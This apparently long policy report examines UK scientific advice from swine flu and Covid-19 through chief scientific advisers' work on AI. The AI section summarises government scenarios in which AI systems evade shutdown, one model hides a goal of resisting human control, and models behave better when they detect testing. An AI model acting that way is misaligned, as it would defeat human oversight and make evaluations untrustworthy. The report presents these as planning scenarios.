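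The rules for advisers who disagree with their department have hardly changed since 2012. If an adviser concluded from confidential tests that an AI model was dangerous, but the department wanted its maker to invest in Britain, the adviser could tell the minister, the permanent secretary and the GCSA. If all three disagreed, the adviser could resign, but could not simply tell the public. The chair of an outside committee would be freer to do so, if the non-disclosure agreement allowed it.

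## Swine flu in 2009 and Covid-19 from 2020

Ministers had ready access to a scientist in the spring of 2020. The GCSA, Sir Patrick Vallance, a clinical pharmacologist who had run research at the drug company GSK, saw the Prime Minister on most days and explained epidemic curves to the country on television. But some things were missing from the scientists' advice by the time it reached ministers, and ministers made some decisions without asking for advice. The government had used the system eleven years earlier for swine flu, a much milder disease.

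### The worst case in 2009

In April 2009 a new strain of influenza, known as swine flu, reached Britain from Mexico, and SAGE met for the first time. The government's plan for a flu pandemic already contained a worst case of 750,000 additional deaths, which assumed that half of 60 million people would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die. Officials used this total for national planning, although they warned in a flu planning document, later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), that combining such figures could mislead because a virus was unlikely to be both so widespread and so deadly.

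In July 2009 the government published a worst case for swine flu in which 30% of people would fall ill and 0.35% of those would die, about 65,000 deaths. Officials cut the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October, and 457 people died in the end.

The severity assumed in July was far too high. Donaldson, Rutter and Ellis (2009), in *Mortality from pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza*, estimated that the virus had killed 26 of every 100,000 people who fell ill in England, with a range from 11 to 66. The July worst case had allowed for 350. Doctors see the sickest patients first and count the mild cases later, so a new disease often looks deadlier at first than it is.

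Dame Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed the response in *The 2009 influenza pandemic* (2010). She declined to say what the correct worst case should be, but recommended that the GCSA convene a working group to review how officials calculated planning scenarios. She also noted that ministers had yet to decide whether to pay for the capacity to handle the full 750,000 deaths. People who mistake a worst case for a forecast will think the scientists exaggerated when the deaths do not occur, and may trust the next warning less.

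Hine also wanted ministers to receive a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". In response, SAGE began agreeing a single view, according to *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025). This is Baroness Hallett's report on the second module of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which she chairs.

### Sixty-one days

Vallance called a precautionary SAGE meeting on 22 January 2020, before Britain had a confirmed case of Covid-19. He chaired it with Sir Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England. The government had designed SAGE for short emergencies such as the ash cloud, but the group had met 105 times by February 2022. More than 350 scientists contributed, and smaller groups did most of the detailed work.

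| Group | Subject | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| SPI-M-O | Modelling the epidemic | Emergency arm of a standing committee on modelling |
| SPI-B | How people would respond to restrictions | Set up in February 2020, on the pattern of a swine flu group |
| NERVTAG | The threat from new respiratory viruses | Standing committee of the health department |
| Environmental Modelling Group | How the virus spread in buildings and other settings | Set up under SAGE during the pandemic |

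After each SAGE meeting, GO-Science officials drafted the minutes, Vallance and Whitty approved them, and the officials circulated them across government. Vallance and Whitty then briefed the Prime Minister and COBR in person. The other scientists on SAGE had no direct contact with the decision-makers.

On 2 March the modelling group wrote that sustained transmission in Britain was "highly likely". It said that if the virus behaved as it had in China and spread unchecked, up to four-fifths of people could catch it and one in a hundred of those infected might die. Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists* noted that the modellers did not spell out that this meant over 500,000 deaths (67 million × 0.8 × 0.01 is about 536,000).

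At this stage SAGE aimed to slow the epidemic and lower its peak, not to stop it. On 5 March it agreed that closing schools would do less than other measures and that protecting older people could begin later, according to *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020). Four days later it advised combining isolation for people with symptoms, isolation for their households, and social distancing for the over-70s. *Potential impact of behavioural and social interventions on an epidemic of Covid-19* (2020) set out this advice and excluded economic, operational and policy considerations. By then Britain had reported 319 cases and five deaths. The New Statesman reported that SAGE thought there was still time and was mainly concerned that people would stop complying if restrictions came too early.

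The 319 cases were a small fraction of the real number, because few people could get a test. SAGE also thought that cases were doubling every five or six days, but by 23 March intensive care admissions suggested every three or four. Over three weeks, an epidemic grows about elevenfold if it doubles every six days and 64-fold if it doubles every three and a half.

On 13 March SAGE concluded that its data had lagged by about a week and that Britain had more cases than the group had thought. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) records that it still held that complete suppression would only cause a second peak. On 16 March the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, asked everyone to avoid non-essential contact, and modellers at Imperial College London published a projection of about 250,000 deaths even under the milder policy. Schools and pubs closed on 20 March. Johnson ordered the lockdown on the evening of 23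 March, 61 days after SAGE's first meeting.

SAGE did not call for a lockdown in February or early March, so ministers had no such advice to overrule. Vallance later said that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the size of the wave precisely with lighter measures, according to BBC News. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* also blamed the UK's four governments for failing to act urgently enough in February.

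### The advisers from other departments

The CSA Network had no formal place in this chain, but many departmental advisers joined SAGE or its subgroups as individuals. Whitty was the health department's adviser until August 2021, while also serving as Chief Medical Officer. He also ran the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which helped fund the RECOVERY trial. In June 2020 that trial showed that a cheap steroid saved lives among severely ill patients. Holding these posts together meant that one person could move quickly from a scientific question to a trial. But Lord Willis had questioned in 2011 whether a chief medical officer could also provide the challenge expected of an adviser, and Whitty co-chaired SAGE as well.

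Dame Angela McLean, then the Ministry of Defence's adviser, became co-chair of the modelling group on 27 March 2020. She briefed journalists on how to read its results, and from January 2021 she often attended meetings of the Covid-19 Taskforce, the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated the response. She also arranged for two modellers to work there part-time. The government was lucky that a specialist in modelling infections already worked in another ministry, and the weekly network meetings made it easy to bring her in.

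The Home Office's adviser, the statistician John Aston, was on the list of SAGE participants that the government published in May 2020. His department also submitted a paper for the SAGE meeting on the day of the lockdown, according to *SAGE meetings, March 2020* (2022).

The devolved governments' arrangements depended on even fewer people. GO-Science invited the Welsh chief scientific adviser to the first SAGE meeting, but he did not attend because health was outside his remit. Rob Orford, his colleague who covered health, had to ask for access and first attended on 11 February. Northern Ireland had no adviser for the whole government. Ian Young, the health department's adviser, held a part-time post with no deputy and was off sick from 12 February to 23 March. Northern Ireland had no expert group of its own to interpret SAGE's papers for ministers until he set one up on 27 April.

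### What the agreed minutes left out

SAGE's minutes gave a single view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist in the modelling group, told the Inquiry that this gave ministers "an overly limited set of options" and steered them along one route. Leon Danon, a modeller from Bristol, said that teams from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group, which made its advice less robust. The minutes also seldom recorded how confident SAGE was, which Whitty thought they should have done from the beginning.

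The two co-chairs did not always agree either. Vallance told the Inquiry that in March 2020 he had wanted to move sooner, while Whitty had worried more about the harm that restrictions would do. Whitty called the difference small. Both said they had explained their disagreements to decision-makers, but a minister who read only the minutes would not have known about them.

There are good reasons to agree a single view. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, argued that a prime minister who received a range of opinions would ask the two senior advisers which one to believe, and end up relying on one person. McLean distinguished consensus from compromise. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, estimated that reaching agreement took two days at most. Officials from other departments could also sit in on the meetings and hear the arguments, although Hallett doubted whether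 they felt able to question the minutes. She concluded that the method had worked on balance, but that future minutes should give levels of confidence and explain what was uncertain.

The advice probably suffered more from leaving out options than from a lack of dissent. John Edmunds of the London School told the Inquiry that the modelling group had been slow to examine lockdowns in detail because he was not sure that "such radical measures were politically acceptable". As with Southwood's working party on BSE, the scientists guessed what ministers would accept, and ministers could not tell that the guess had shaped the advice. Danon's broader panel would not have fixed this unless somebody had told its members to consider measures they would otherwise have ruled out.

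Poor requests from government made the problem worse. Vallance said officials often asked questions that were too detailed for the evidence, and the modellers were overwhelmed by requests to test very specific scenarios. The behavioural scientists received vague questions. Departments also approached the subgroups directly, often with deadlines that Catherine Noakes, who chaired the Environmental Modelling Group, called "almost impossible". James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural group, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". The Cabinet Office and GO-Science began sorting and tracking requests in the summer of 2020.

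Johnson looked for dissent outside SAGE, and on 20 September he met scientists who doubted the case for new restrictions, including Carl Heneghan of Oxford and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. The next day SAGE advised ministers to consider a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but Johnson did not announce a second lockdown until 31 October. Hearing the critics was sensible, but he did so in a separate meeting. If SAGE's minutes had recorded minority views, they could have set the objections beside SAGE's answers.

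The government justified the lockdown it announced in October partly with draft worst-case scenarios. As in 2009, people took these for predictions and blamed the modellers when deaths did not reach those levels.

### Twenty-three thousand deaths

According to the Inquiry, the government might have avoided a lockdown if it had introduced isolation and distancing before 16 March 2020. Once it had missed that chance, the Inquiry thought, it should have locked down on that day or immediately afterwards. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that locking down then would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000.

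The estimate came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial. It matches the team's calculation, published in 2021, of 48,600 first-wave deaths with the actual lockdown and 25,600 with one a week earlier. The range for the second figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have prevented as few as about 10,000 deaths or as many as about 33,000.

If infections had been doubling every three and a half days until 23 March, a week's delay would have quadrupled them, and a lockdown a week earlier might have prevented three-quarters of the deaths. The model's estimate is about half, probably in part because people were already seeing less of each other after Johnson's appeal on 16 March.

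*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that Heneghan and his colleague Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact. Their criticism of the presentation has merit, because nobody can observe what would have happened, and the model has to assume that people would have obeyed the same order a week earlier, when fewer had died. The count also stops on 1 July, and a smaller first wave would have left more people without immunity in the autumn. Ferguson, a member of SAGE in March 2020, was also partly judging a policy that his own team had helped to shape, as Keeling did with the foot-and-mouth cull.

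When infections double every few days, a week's delay still leads to many more deaths on any reasonable assumption. But the figure of 23,000 deserves much less confidence than the Inquiry's headline implied.

### Half-price meals

In August 2020 the Treasury's Eat Out to Help Out scheme paid half the cost of meals in restaurants, cafés and pubs from Monday to Wednesday, up to £10 a person. The Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, proposed the scheme and Johnson agreed to it.

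The Treasury did not consult SAGE, Vallance or Whitty on the Eat Out to Help Out scheme before announcing it on 8 July 2020. Vallance told the Inquiry that he had not known of it in advance and that it would obviously increase transmission. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported the Inquiry's conclusion that the government had devised the scheme "in the absence of any scientific advice" and that it undermined public health messages.

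The Treasury defended the scheme. *The Eat Out To Help Out Scheme and VAT Relief For Hospitality* (2026), an official account that the Inquiry published, describes the scheme as relying on premises following "Covid-Secure" rules, which the government had drawn up with health and scientific experts. The government had already decided to reopen restaurants, and ministers feared widespread unemployment. Sunak told the Inquiry that the advisers had had nearly a month between the announcement and the launch to object. But advice on whether a restaurant can open safely does not settle whether the state should pay people to fill it. An adviser who learns of a policy at the same time as the public is also poorly placed to stop it, as Paul Wiles found with identity cards.

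Edmunds called the scheme "unwise" that autumn and said he could not think of many epidemiologists who had thought it a good idea, according to PoliticsHome's *A Sage Scientist Has Warned The Treasury*. Economists have since found evidence that the extra customers raised infections, though the size of the effect is still uncertain.

The Treasury had no outside scientist as its chief scientific adviser, so nobody there was likely to raise the objection early. It was also short of economic analysis. The government had no economic equivalent of SAGE. Officials had considered setting one up in June 2020, but decided that the Treasury already had the expertise. Yet the Treasury produced no estimate of the jobs and output that would be lost with a lockdown or without one. In October 2020 Johnson wrote, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis". When the Treasury adapted a simple teaching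 model of the epidemic for its own use, McLean said she had no confidence in its ability to do so.

### "Following the science"

Ministers said they were "following the science", or something close to it, at half of the 30 press conferences the UK government held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. At first the government would not release the scientific advice. It published the first SAGE papers on 20 March, the names of participants on 4 May and the minutes on 29 May. In the meantime Sir David King, the GCSA during the foot-and-mouth outbreak, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, largely in response to this secrecy.

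Hallett objected to the slogan because it implied that scientists had dictated the policy and that they all agreed. Ministers were also weighing jobs, schooling and public consent, as they should, but did not publish the economic advice they received. Vallance came to think the phrase had been a poor choice because it conflated advice with policy. He suspected that some people had wanted to "slightly hide behind" the science.

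The scientists suffered for it. Men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Van-Tam's family received threats that their throats would be cut, and police asked them to leave home for a few days. Devi Sridhar, an Edinburgh professor who advised the Scottish Government without pay, told the Inquiry that she did not know whether she would do it again. Whitty still favoured publishing advice by default, but warned that publishing names could drive away the best advisers. An academic who advises on a bitterly contested AI policy could face similar abuse.

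### Groupthink and the government's replies

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned for flu and assumed that any other new infection would kill a couple of hundred people at most. The Inquiry attributed this partly to groupthink, finding that ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did not challenge it enough, and that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent. It recommended planning for several scenarios instead of a single worst case, using "red teams" of outsiders to challenge official plans, and holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years.

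The government held such an exercise, called Pegasus, in September and October 2025. Expert groups now examine the assessments behind the National Risk Register, which gives specialists a regular opportunity to object before officials settle the scores. Volcanologists had no such opportunity in 2009. How useful the groups are will depend on whether someone on each panel is willing to dispute an assumption that everyone else shares. The register still describes each risk through a reasonable worst-case scenario.

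The second report, in November 2025, made 19 recommendations. Five were on scientific advice, and one of those concerned only Northern Ireland. The UK Government (2026) replied to the other four in March.

| Inquiry's recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Invite the devolved governments to SAGE from the start | Done; their chief scientific advisers may observe from the outset |
| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls | GO-Science has a register and will widen its selection; open calls are a "longer-term ambition" |
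| Publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible | GO-Science will try to publish SAGE papers as soon as practicable; no firm commitment on economic advice |
| Give advisers clear terms, pay where needed, and help with security | Wellbeing and security advice already exists; new terms by 2027, with guidance on compensating employers |

The reply on publication is the weakest. Under SAGE's guidance, which the government updated in 2024, papers will appear "as and when appropriate", and the government of the day can hold back advice if it thinks release would cause harm. The Inquiry also accepted exceptions, including for national security. But the exception for harm is so broad that ministers could use it to withhold almost any embarrassing paper, and probably most of the evidence in an AI emergency.

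### The taskforce that could buy things

A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argued that nobody had proposed a convincing alternative to SAGE for pandemic advice. That may be right, but SAGE could not carry out what it advised. Vallance proposed a separate body for vaccines, and the government launched the Vaccine Taskforce on 17 April 2020. He and Van-Tam led it at first.

Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in new medicines, said in a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that she and Vallance both thought the work needed a dedicated team with industry experience. She became chair of that team, the Vaccine Taskforce, in May. The taskforce sat within the business department, but she reported directly to the Prime Minister, according to the UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020). Its main objective was to secure promising vaccines for the population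 as quickly as possible. It also aimed to help supply other countries and strengthen Britain's own vaccine industry.

| | SAGE | Vaccine Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Give ministers one scientific view | Obtain vaccines |
| Head | GCSA, with the Chief Medical Officer | Kate Bingham, from May 2020 |
| Reported to | COBR, later other ministerial committees | Prime Minister |
| People | Government scientists and mostly unpaid academics | A dedicated team of industry specialists and officials |
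| Money | Very little | Billions of pounds for contracts |
| Result | Advice that ministers could reject | Contracts that it negotiated and ministers approved |

The taskforce bought several kinds of vaccine before anyone knew which would work. According to the National Audit Office, by December 2020 the government had signed contracts worth about £2.9 billion for five vaccines, including £914 million paid in advance that it could not recover if the vaccines failed. The first patient outside a trial received the Pfizer vaccine on 8 December. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett praised the taskforce and the government's willingness to fund vaccines that might fail. She also credited existing research networks and a flexible medicines regulator, so the taskforce's structure was not the only reason for its success.

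Its job was also easier to define than SAGE's. Almost everybody wanted a vaccine, companies wanted to sell one, and trials would show whether it worked. SAGE had to advise on measures that harmed some people to protect others. A body whose success depends on buying a product is badly placed to question whether the government should want it. The government nevertheless copied the model for AI in 2023.

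### What access could not fix

Vallance and Whitty had superb access to ministers by the standard of the 2012 Lords inquiry. Below them, access depended on which meeting handled a decision. Between March and May 2020 the government ran much of its response through new ministerial groups, and Vallance was unsure how scientific advice reached them. The Treasury could design a national subsidy for indoor dining without meeting a scientist.

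SAGE's outside members were independent of the departments, and Vallance and Whitty were careful not to tell them what ministers discussed in private. This protection was limited, since Edmunds's evidence shows that he still anticipated political reactions nobody had described to him. If the government had told scientists what it wanted to achieve, they would have had to guess less. They might also have been tempted to tailor their advice, so somebody would have had to insist that they model unpopular options too.

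The scientists had the greatest technical depth of any case so far, with several modelling teams, virologists, behavioural scientists and doctors working at once, but ministers often could not use this expertise. Vallance wrote in his diary on 22 July 2020 that Johnson had struggled with the idea of doubling times and "just couldn't get it". Hallett recommended training ministers and officials in basic scientific and modelling concepts at the start of an emergency. This would help, but a prime minister has little time for training in a crisis, and departmental advisers could do much of the explaining beforehand.

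Coordination depended on people who already knew each other. Medley said that links between the modellers and the behavioural scientists were "non-existent initially", although epidemic forecasts depend heavily on how people behave. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, even after Covid-19, modellers, clinicians and behavioural experts again worked largely apart.

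## What chief scientific advisers have done on AI since 2023

Dame Angela McLean became Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) on 1 April 2023, the same spring the government announced its taskforce on advanced AI. Soon afterwards, she attended Cabinet for an early discussion of AI. In July, at her first hearing with MPs as GCSA, she named AI as one of her five priorities.

### Advice before the Bletchley summit

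At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's 2023 hearing, *The work of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, McLean said she would give independent scientific advice on AI, make sure the taskforce had enough expertise behind it, and offer it "constructive challenge". She spoke to the science department's AI officials "close on daily" but had not yet met alone with the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak.

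The MPs asked McLean about a warning from Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's advisers, that AI models expected within two years could be dangerous enough to kill many people. She neither endorsed nor rejected it. She said the newest models' abilities had surprised the people who built them, whereas engineers normally know what they have made. She wanted the government to be able to measure how safe these products were without hindering their use, and she called herself "a real AI optimist". This was a fair account of the uncertainty, but like Southwood's working party on BSE, she did not say what evidence would make her more worried.

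She was more specific about the international AI safety summit that Sunak had called for that autumn. She had heard a suggestion that it should aim for something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for every government, and she thought an authoritative assessment of the risks would be extremely useful. Countries could share such an assessment without first agreeing on values. The summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, led to one under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

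McLean had less to do with regulation. The government had published its AI white paper just before she took office, and she admitted that she had not read the passage on cross-border risks. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether she should make her advice public if ministers ignored it. She replied that public interest was "a very important consideration" but did not promise to publish.

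In 2023, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) drew up scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030, with help from more than 70 experts. The team picked five important and highly uncertain factors: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, how widely people would adopt it, and geopolitics. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. The team eliminated the implausible and contradictory ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the final five.

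GO-Science published the full *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in April 2025, nearly a year and a half after the summit. McLean had told MPs in 2023 that "the 40-page report six months later" was often not the right thing. Officials may have seen the scenarios sooner, but outside experts had to wait for the full report, and AI changed greatly in the meantime.

### "A question you should ask of DSIT"

By October 2024, when McLean appeared before the Lords Science and Technology Committee, the government had an AI safety institute and the questions were mostly about how officials used AI. She described a "work in progress" group that she ran with Steven Riley of the UK Health Security Agency, where officials introducing generative AI tools in different departments spoke frankly about the difficulties. A tool that worked in one department could rarely be copied to another because their computer systems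 were old and incompatible.

The peers also asked how the government would avoid another Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose faults led to the prosecution of innocent branch managers. McLean said the Royal Society thinks people should be able to understand how an AI system works and why it reached a conclusion, and to contest the result. She agreed that people caught up in the Horizon scandal had not been allowed to do that.

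Lord Wei asked about catastrophic risks, and whether anyone concerned with safety could stop a system that was going too far. McLean said this would need new regulation, which was under discussion, and that the government was well placed because the safety institute advised it from the inside. Wei asked whether officials could only talk to each other until there was new regulation. McLean answered that this was "a question you should ask of DSIT, not of me" (the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology).

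DSIT was responsible for AI regulation, so the answer was constitutionally correct. But the GCSA's job is to advise the Prime Minister on science that affects several departments, and whether anyone can halt a dangerous AI system is such a question. After 2023 her public role in AI safety shrank as the specialist institute took on the subject.

McLean said little in public about AI risk in 2025. In January, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed investors with a cheap and capable model, an MP asked how she prepared for shocks such as "a Chinese AI system suddenly appearing out of nowhere". She described her office's horizon scanning and the experts who tell departments about odd developments in their fields, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She did not say whether anyone had predicted DeepSeek's model. She also called it "a bad question"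 to ask departments how much they spend on AI, because AI, like statistics, is part of so much of their work. That December, *Celebrating excellent science advice at the heart of decision making* (McLean, 2025) took its examples from health, emergencies and the weather, not AI.

The Council for Science and Technology is another possible route to the Prime Minister, who appoints its members from senior figures in science, engineering and technology. McLean co-chairs it with Lord Browne, a former head of BP. Civil Service World's *Burnham advised to create cross-government chemicals taskforce* (2026) reported that the council had written to the Prime Minister that summer because responsibility for the chemicals industry was "fragmented across departmental agendas". Several departments share responsibility for AI too. According to the council's *Membership* page, it can invite outsiders to join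 a sub-group for a particular project, so it could bring in AI specialists without appointing them permanently.

### Five futures for 2030

The adviser system's most substantial public work on AI is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026. It replaced the earlier set of scenarios. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and DSIT helped to produce it, and McLean wrote the foreword.

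GO-Science explained that too much had changed since 2023. It cited the nonprofit METR, which measures the length of software tasks that the best AI models can complete about half the time. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. GO-Science warned that the measure covers only software engineering and that a 50% success rate is far from reliable.

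The team kept the 2023 method but rewrote all the evidence and separated job losses from adoption, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. A high score for security means AI systems stay under human control and do what people intend. A high score for access means many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high score for job displacement means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

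| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In **Slow Burn**, AI progress slows after 2028 and a fall in the AI market weakens the economy for a time. AI writes nearly all software, but people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. Many organisations restrict what AI may do on its own. Criminals use AI, though defences generally keep up.

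In **Open Frontier**, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download and alter have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Businesses benefit from cheap AI, and so do attackers, who can automate hacking campaigns lasting weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

In **Augmented Growth**, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does. Serious accidents have pushed developers to make their systems safer, and allied countries have agreed common standards. People still check most of the work, unemployment is stable and the economy booms.

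In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies supply most of it and employers use it to replace staff. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad.

In the **Take-Off** scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all intellectual tasks from 2029. During training, the leading system acquires a goal of resisting human control, and its developers don't notice. It hides this goal, and because the United States is in an arms race with China, officials dismiss the warning signs and give it control of critical systems. GO-Science says that in the most extreme case this could become an existential threat in the 2030s.

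The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have equally capable AI but very different levels of harm, because in Open Frontier almost anyone can obtain a model and remove its safeguards. A department that tracks only the models' capabilities could therefore miss the danger. The only scenario with the most capable AI also has the least control over it, so officials who want to test a plan against extremely capable, well-controlled AI will have to adapt one of the scenarios.

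GO-Science defined the lowest capability score as AI that cannot make scientific breakthroughs on its own by 2030. By December 2026 that score already looked too low, at least in mathematics, so departments should not treat the Slow Burn scenario as the safe assumption.

### Using the scenarios

GO-Science offers the scenarios to the whole of government as a common starting point, and expects policy teams to work out what each would mean for their own subject. It recommends three kinds of exercise. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps needed now. In stress testing, they assess how an existing policy would perform in all five scenarios. In the third, they introduce a sudden shock and see what fails.

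Suppose a ministry plans to let AI agents answer most enquiries about benefits. In Open Frontier, the service would face frequent cyber-attacks. In Transformation Economy, the ministry would probably depend on one of two foreign suppliers. In Augmented Growth, it would compete for scarce computing power, and staff who had forgotten how to work without AI would struggle when it failed. Keeping enough trained people to run the service by hand would help in all three scenarios, so the ministry could decide to do that without knowing which one would occur.

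The guidance also tells officials to ask how they would know which future they were heading towards, and what they would have to measure. GO-Science addresses this question to policy teams, although futures analysis is a formal duty of departmental advisers, who are better placed than most officials to choose the measurements.

The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it might make. They also leave out probabilities, because GO-Science considers the future of AI too uncertain to estimate them. This is reasonable, and it may prevent people from mistaking worst cases for forecasts, as they did in 2009 and 2020. However, the National Risk Register needs a likelihood for every risk, so the Cabinet Office's planners cannot add the Take-Off scenario until somebody estimates its probability. The scenarios also don't show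 how much a minister should spend on preparing for it.

According to the Government Office for Science, departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. This is encouraging, but it shows only that officials found the scenarios useful for discussion, not that the scenarios changed any decisions.

### Chris Johnson and the CrowdStrike failure

The science department was responsible for AI from its creation in February 2023 but had no chief scientific adviser (CSA) for its first 17 months, including during the Bletchley summit. McLean told MPs in July 2023 that the department "desperately needs its own CSA".

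Chris Johnson became chief scientific adviser at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2024. He had been head of computing science at Glasgow University and a senior manager at Queen's University Belfast. His official biography, *Professor Chris Johnson*, describes research on systems that operators cannot safely switch off when they suspect malicious software. He has worked on the cyber security of airports and nuclear sites. For the Ministry of Defence he developed ways to introduce machine learning into military systems, including safety requirements. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Chief Scientific Adviser, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, UK government*, he also sat on the National Cyber Advisory Board, which the Deputy Prime Minister chaired.

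The CrowdStrike outage happened that same month and at first looked like a cyber-attack. Many of the affected organisations did not know they had CrowdStrike's software, because it came inside products they had bought from someone else. Johnson told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the cyber team could simply say "it's not cyber" if the plan was too narrow.

Officials could also mistake an attack for an ordinary bug, since attackers have disguised malicious software as one. The new approach, which the National Cyber Security Centre also helped develop, therefore lets officials respond before they know the cause. Johnson thought the government was much better prepared after six months. This is his own account, and so far no similar failure has publicly tested the arrangements.

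The same problem would be worse with AI. If an AI agent started deleting a hospital's records, the cause could be a programming error, an outsider who had hijacked the agent, or the model's own unintended behaviour. Each would need different experts, but the symptoms might look identical in the first hours. In Open Frontier, all three happen within the same few years. The CrowdStrike incident was not about AI, but it is the clearest public case of a departmental adviser improving the government's readiness for an AI emergency.

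Johnson's post moved away from AI after DSIT was broken up in July 2026. AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, while Johnson became chief scientific adviser at the new business and science department, according to *In Conversation with Professor Chris Johnson*, an event notice from ARMA, the association of research managers. The brief of the new department's science minister includes quantum technology and engineering biology but not AI, according to the government's page *Chris McDonald MP*.

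Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, said in its *Changes to government science department* that science must in no way be a "junior partner" in the merged department. The change also left the adviser who best understood the safety of machine learning outside the department responsible for it. He can still raise AI at the Network's weekly meeting, but he is no longer involved automatically, as a departmental adviser is supposed to be.

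### The other departments

Lucy Chappell, the health department's adviser, has the clearest public record on AI after Johnson. Her work on AI is mostly about putting it to use. She told the MPs in January 2025 that the research institute she runs had supported Brainomix, an AI tool that reads brain scans and shortens the wait for stroke treatment. She saw "huge opportunities" in AI that replaces existing steps in a patient's care rather than adding new ones. She can test these tools the way doctors test treatments, by comparing patients' outcomes. General-purpose models are harder to test because nobody can list everything people will do with them.

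The Ministry of Defence has the strongest reasons to think about hostile uses of AI, but its representatives at the same hearing mentioned AI only in passing and talked more about quantum technology and directed-energy weapons. Tim Dafforn, a biochemist, has since become the ministry's chief scientific adviser.

Brooke Rogers, who studies how people respond to threats such as terrorism, advises the Home Office, and Michael Thomas advises the education department. At transport, Patricia Thornley succeeded Sarah Sharples, whose term ended in October 2025. The Department for Transport's *Professor Patricia Thornley appointed as new DfT Chief Scientific Adviser* quotes her on the duty to supply scientific evidence for decisions. These departments face serious questions about AI, including fabricated child abuse images, driverless cars and cheating in exams. Most of what their advisers have told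 ministers about these questions is not public.

A departmental adviser's notes to a minister are normally confidential, and officials rarely say which parts of a published strategy the adviser wrote or changed. The public record therefore understates the advisers' work by an unknown amount. Failure is also hard to detect, because the record could look the same if an adviser had never raised AI with the minister.

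### How much computing the advisers know

The UK government's May 2026 list of the CSA Network does not include members' disciplines. At least three members have a background in computing or data science: Johnson; Tom Crick, a computer scientist who advises the culture department; and Emily Shuckburgh, the energy department's adviser, a climate scientist whose Cambridge professorship is in environmental data science. McLean and Sir John Edmunds, the foreign ministry's adviser, have spent their careers building mathematical models of epidemics, so they could follow the statistics in an AI study.

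Most of the others come from fields further from AI. Chappell is an obstetrician. Anjali Goswami, at the environment department, is an evolutionary biologist, according to New India Abroad's *Anjali Goswami to be UK's new Chief Scientific Adviser* (2025). In October 2026 the housing ministry announced the appointment of an independent Chief Construction and Scientific Adviser, according to Designing Buildings' *Chief Construction and Scientific Adviser* (2026). Such choices make sense for departments that deal mainly with farming, wildlife or unsafe buildings. Few departments will choose an AI specialist to advise on everything they do, so the Network will probably always have only a handful of them.

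McLean thinks this matters less than it seems. In 2023 she described to MPs a "T-shaped" career, in which a scientist learns one subject in depth and then works across many. Such a scientist knows the limits of their knowledge in the other subjects and finds people who know more. In 2024 she told peers that any working scientist can spot a badly designed experiment, such as one with no control group. This is a strength because many claims about AI rest on weak tests, and an obstetrician who runs clinical trials may see the flaw sooner than an enthusiastic software developer.

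General scientific expertise is less useful where AI differs from what other scientists study. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an advanced AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The Government Office for Science expects AI to become harder to evaluate as it improves, and in Take-Off the system's faults seem isolated and its developers' repairs seem to work. A well-designed trial could then give a falsely reassuring result. An adviser needs to know about AI in particular, or have someone close by who does, to suspect this.

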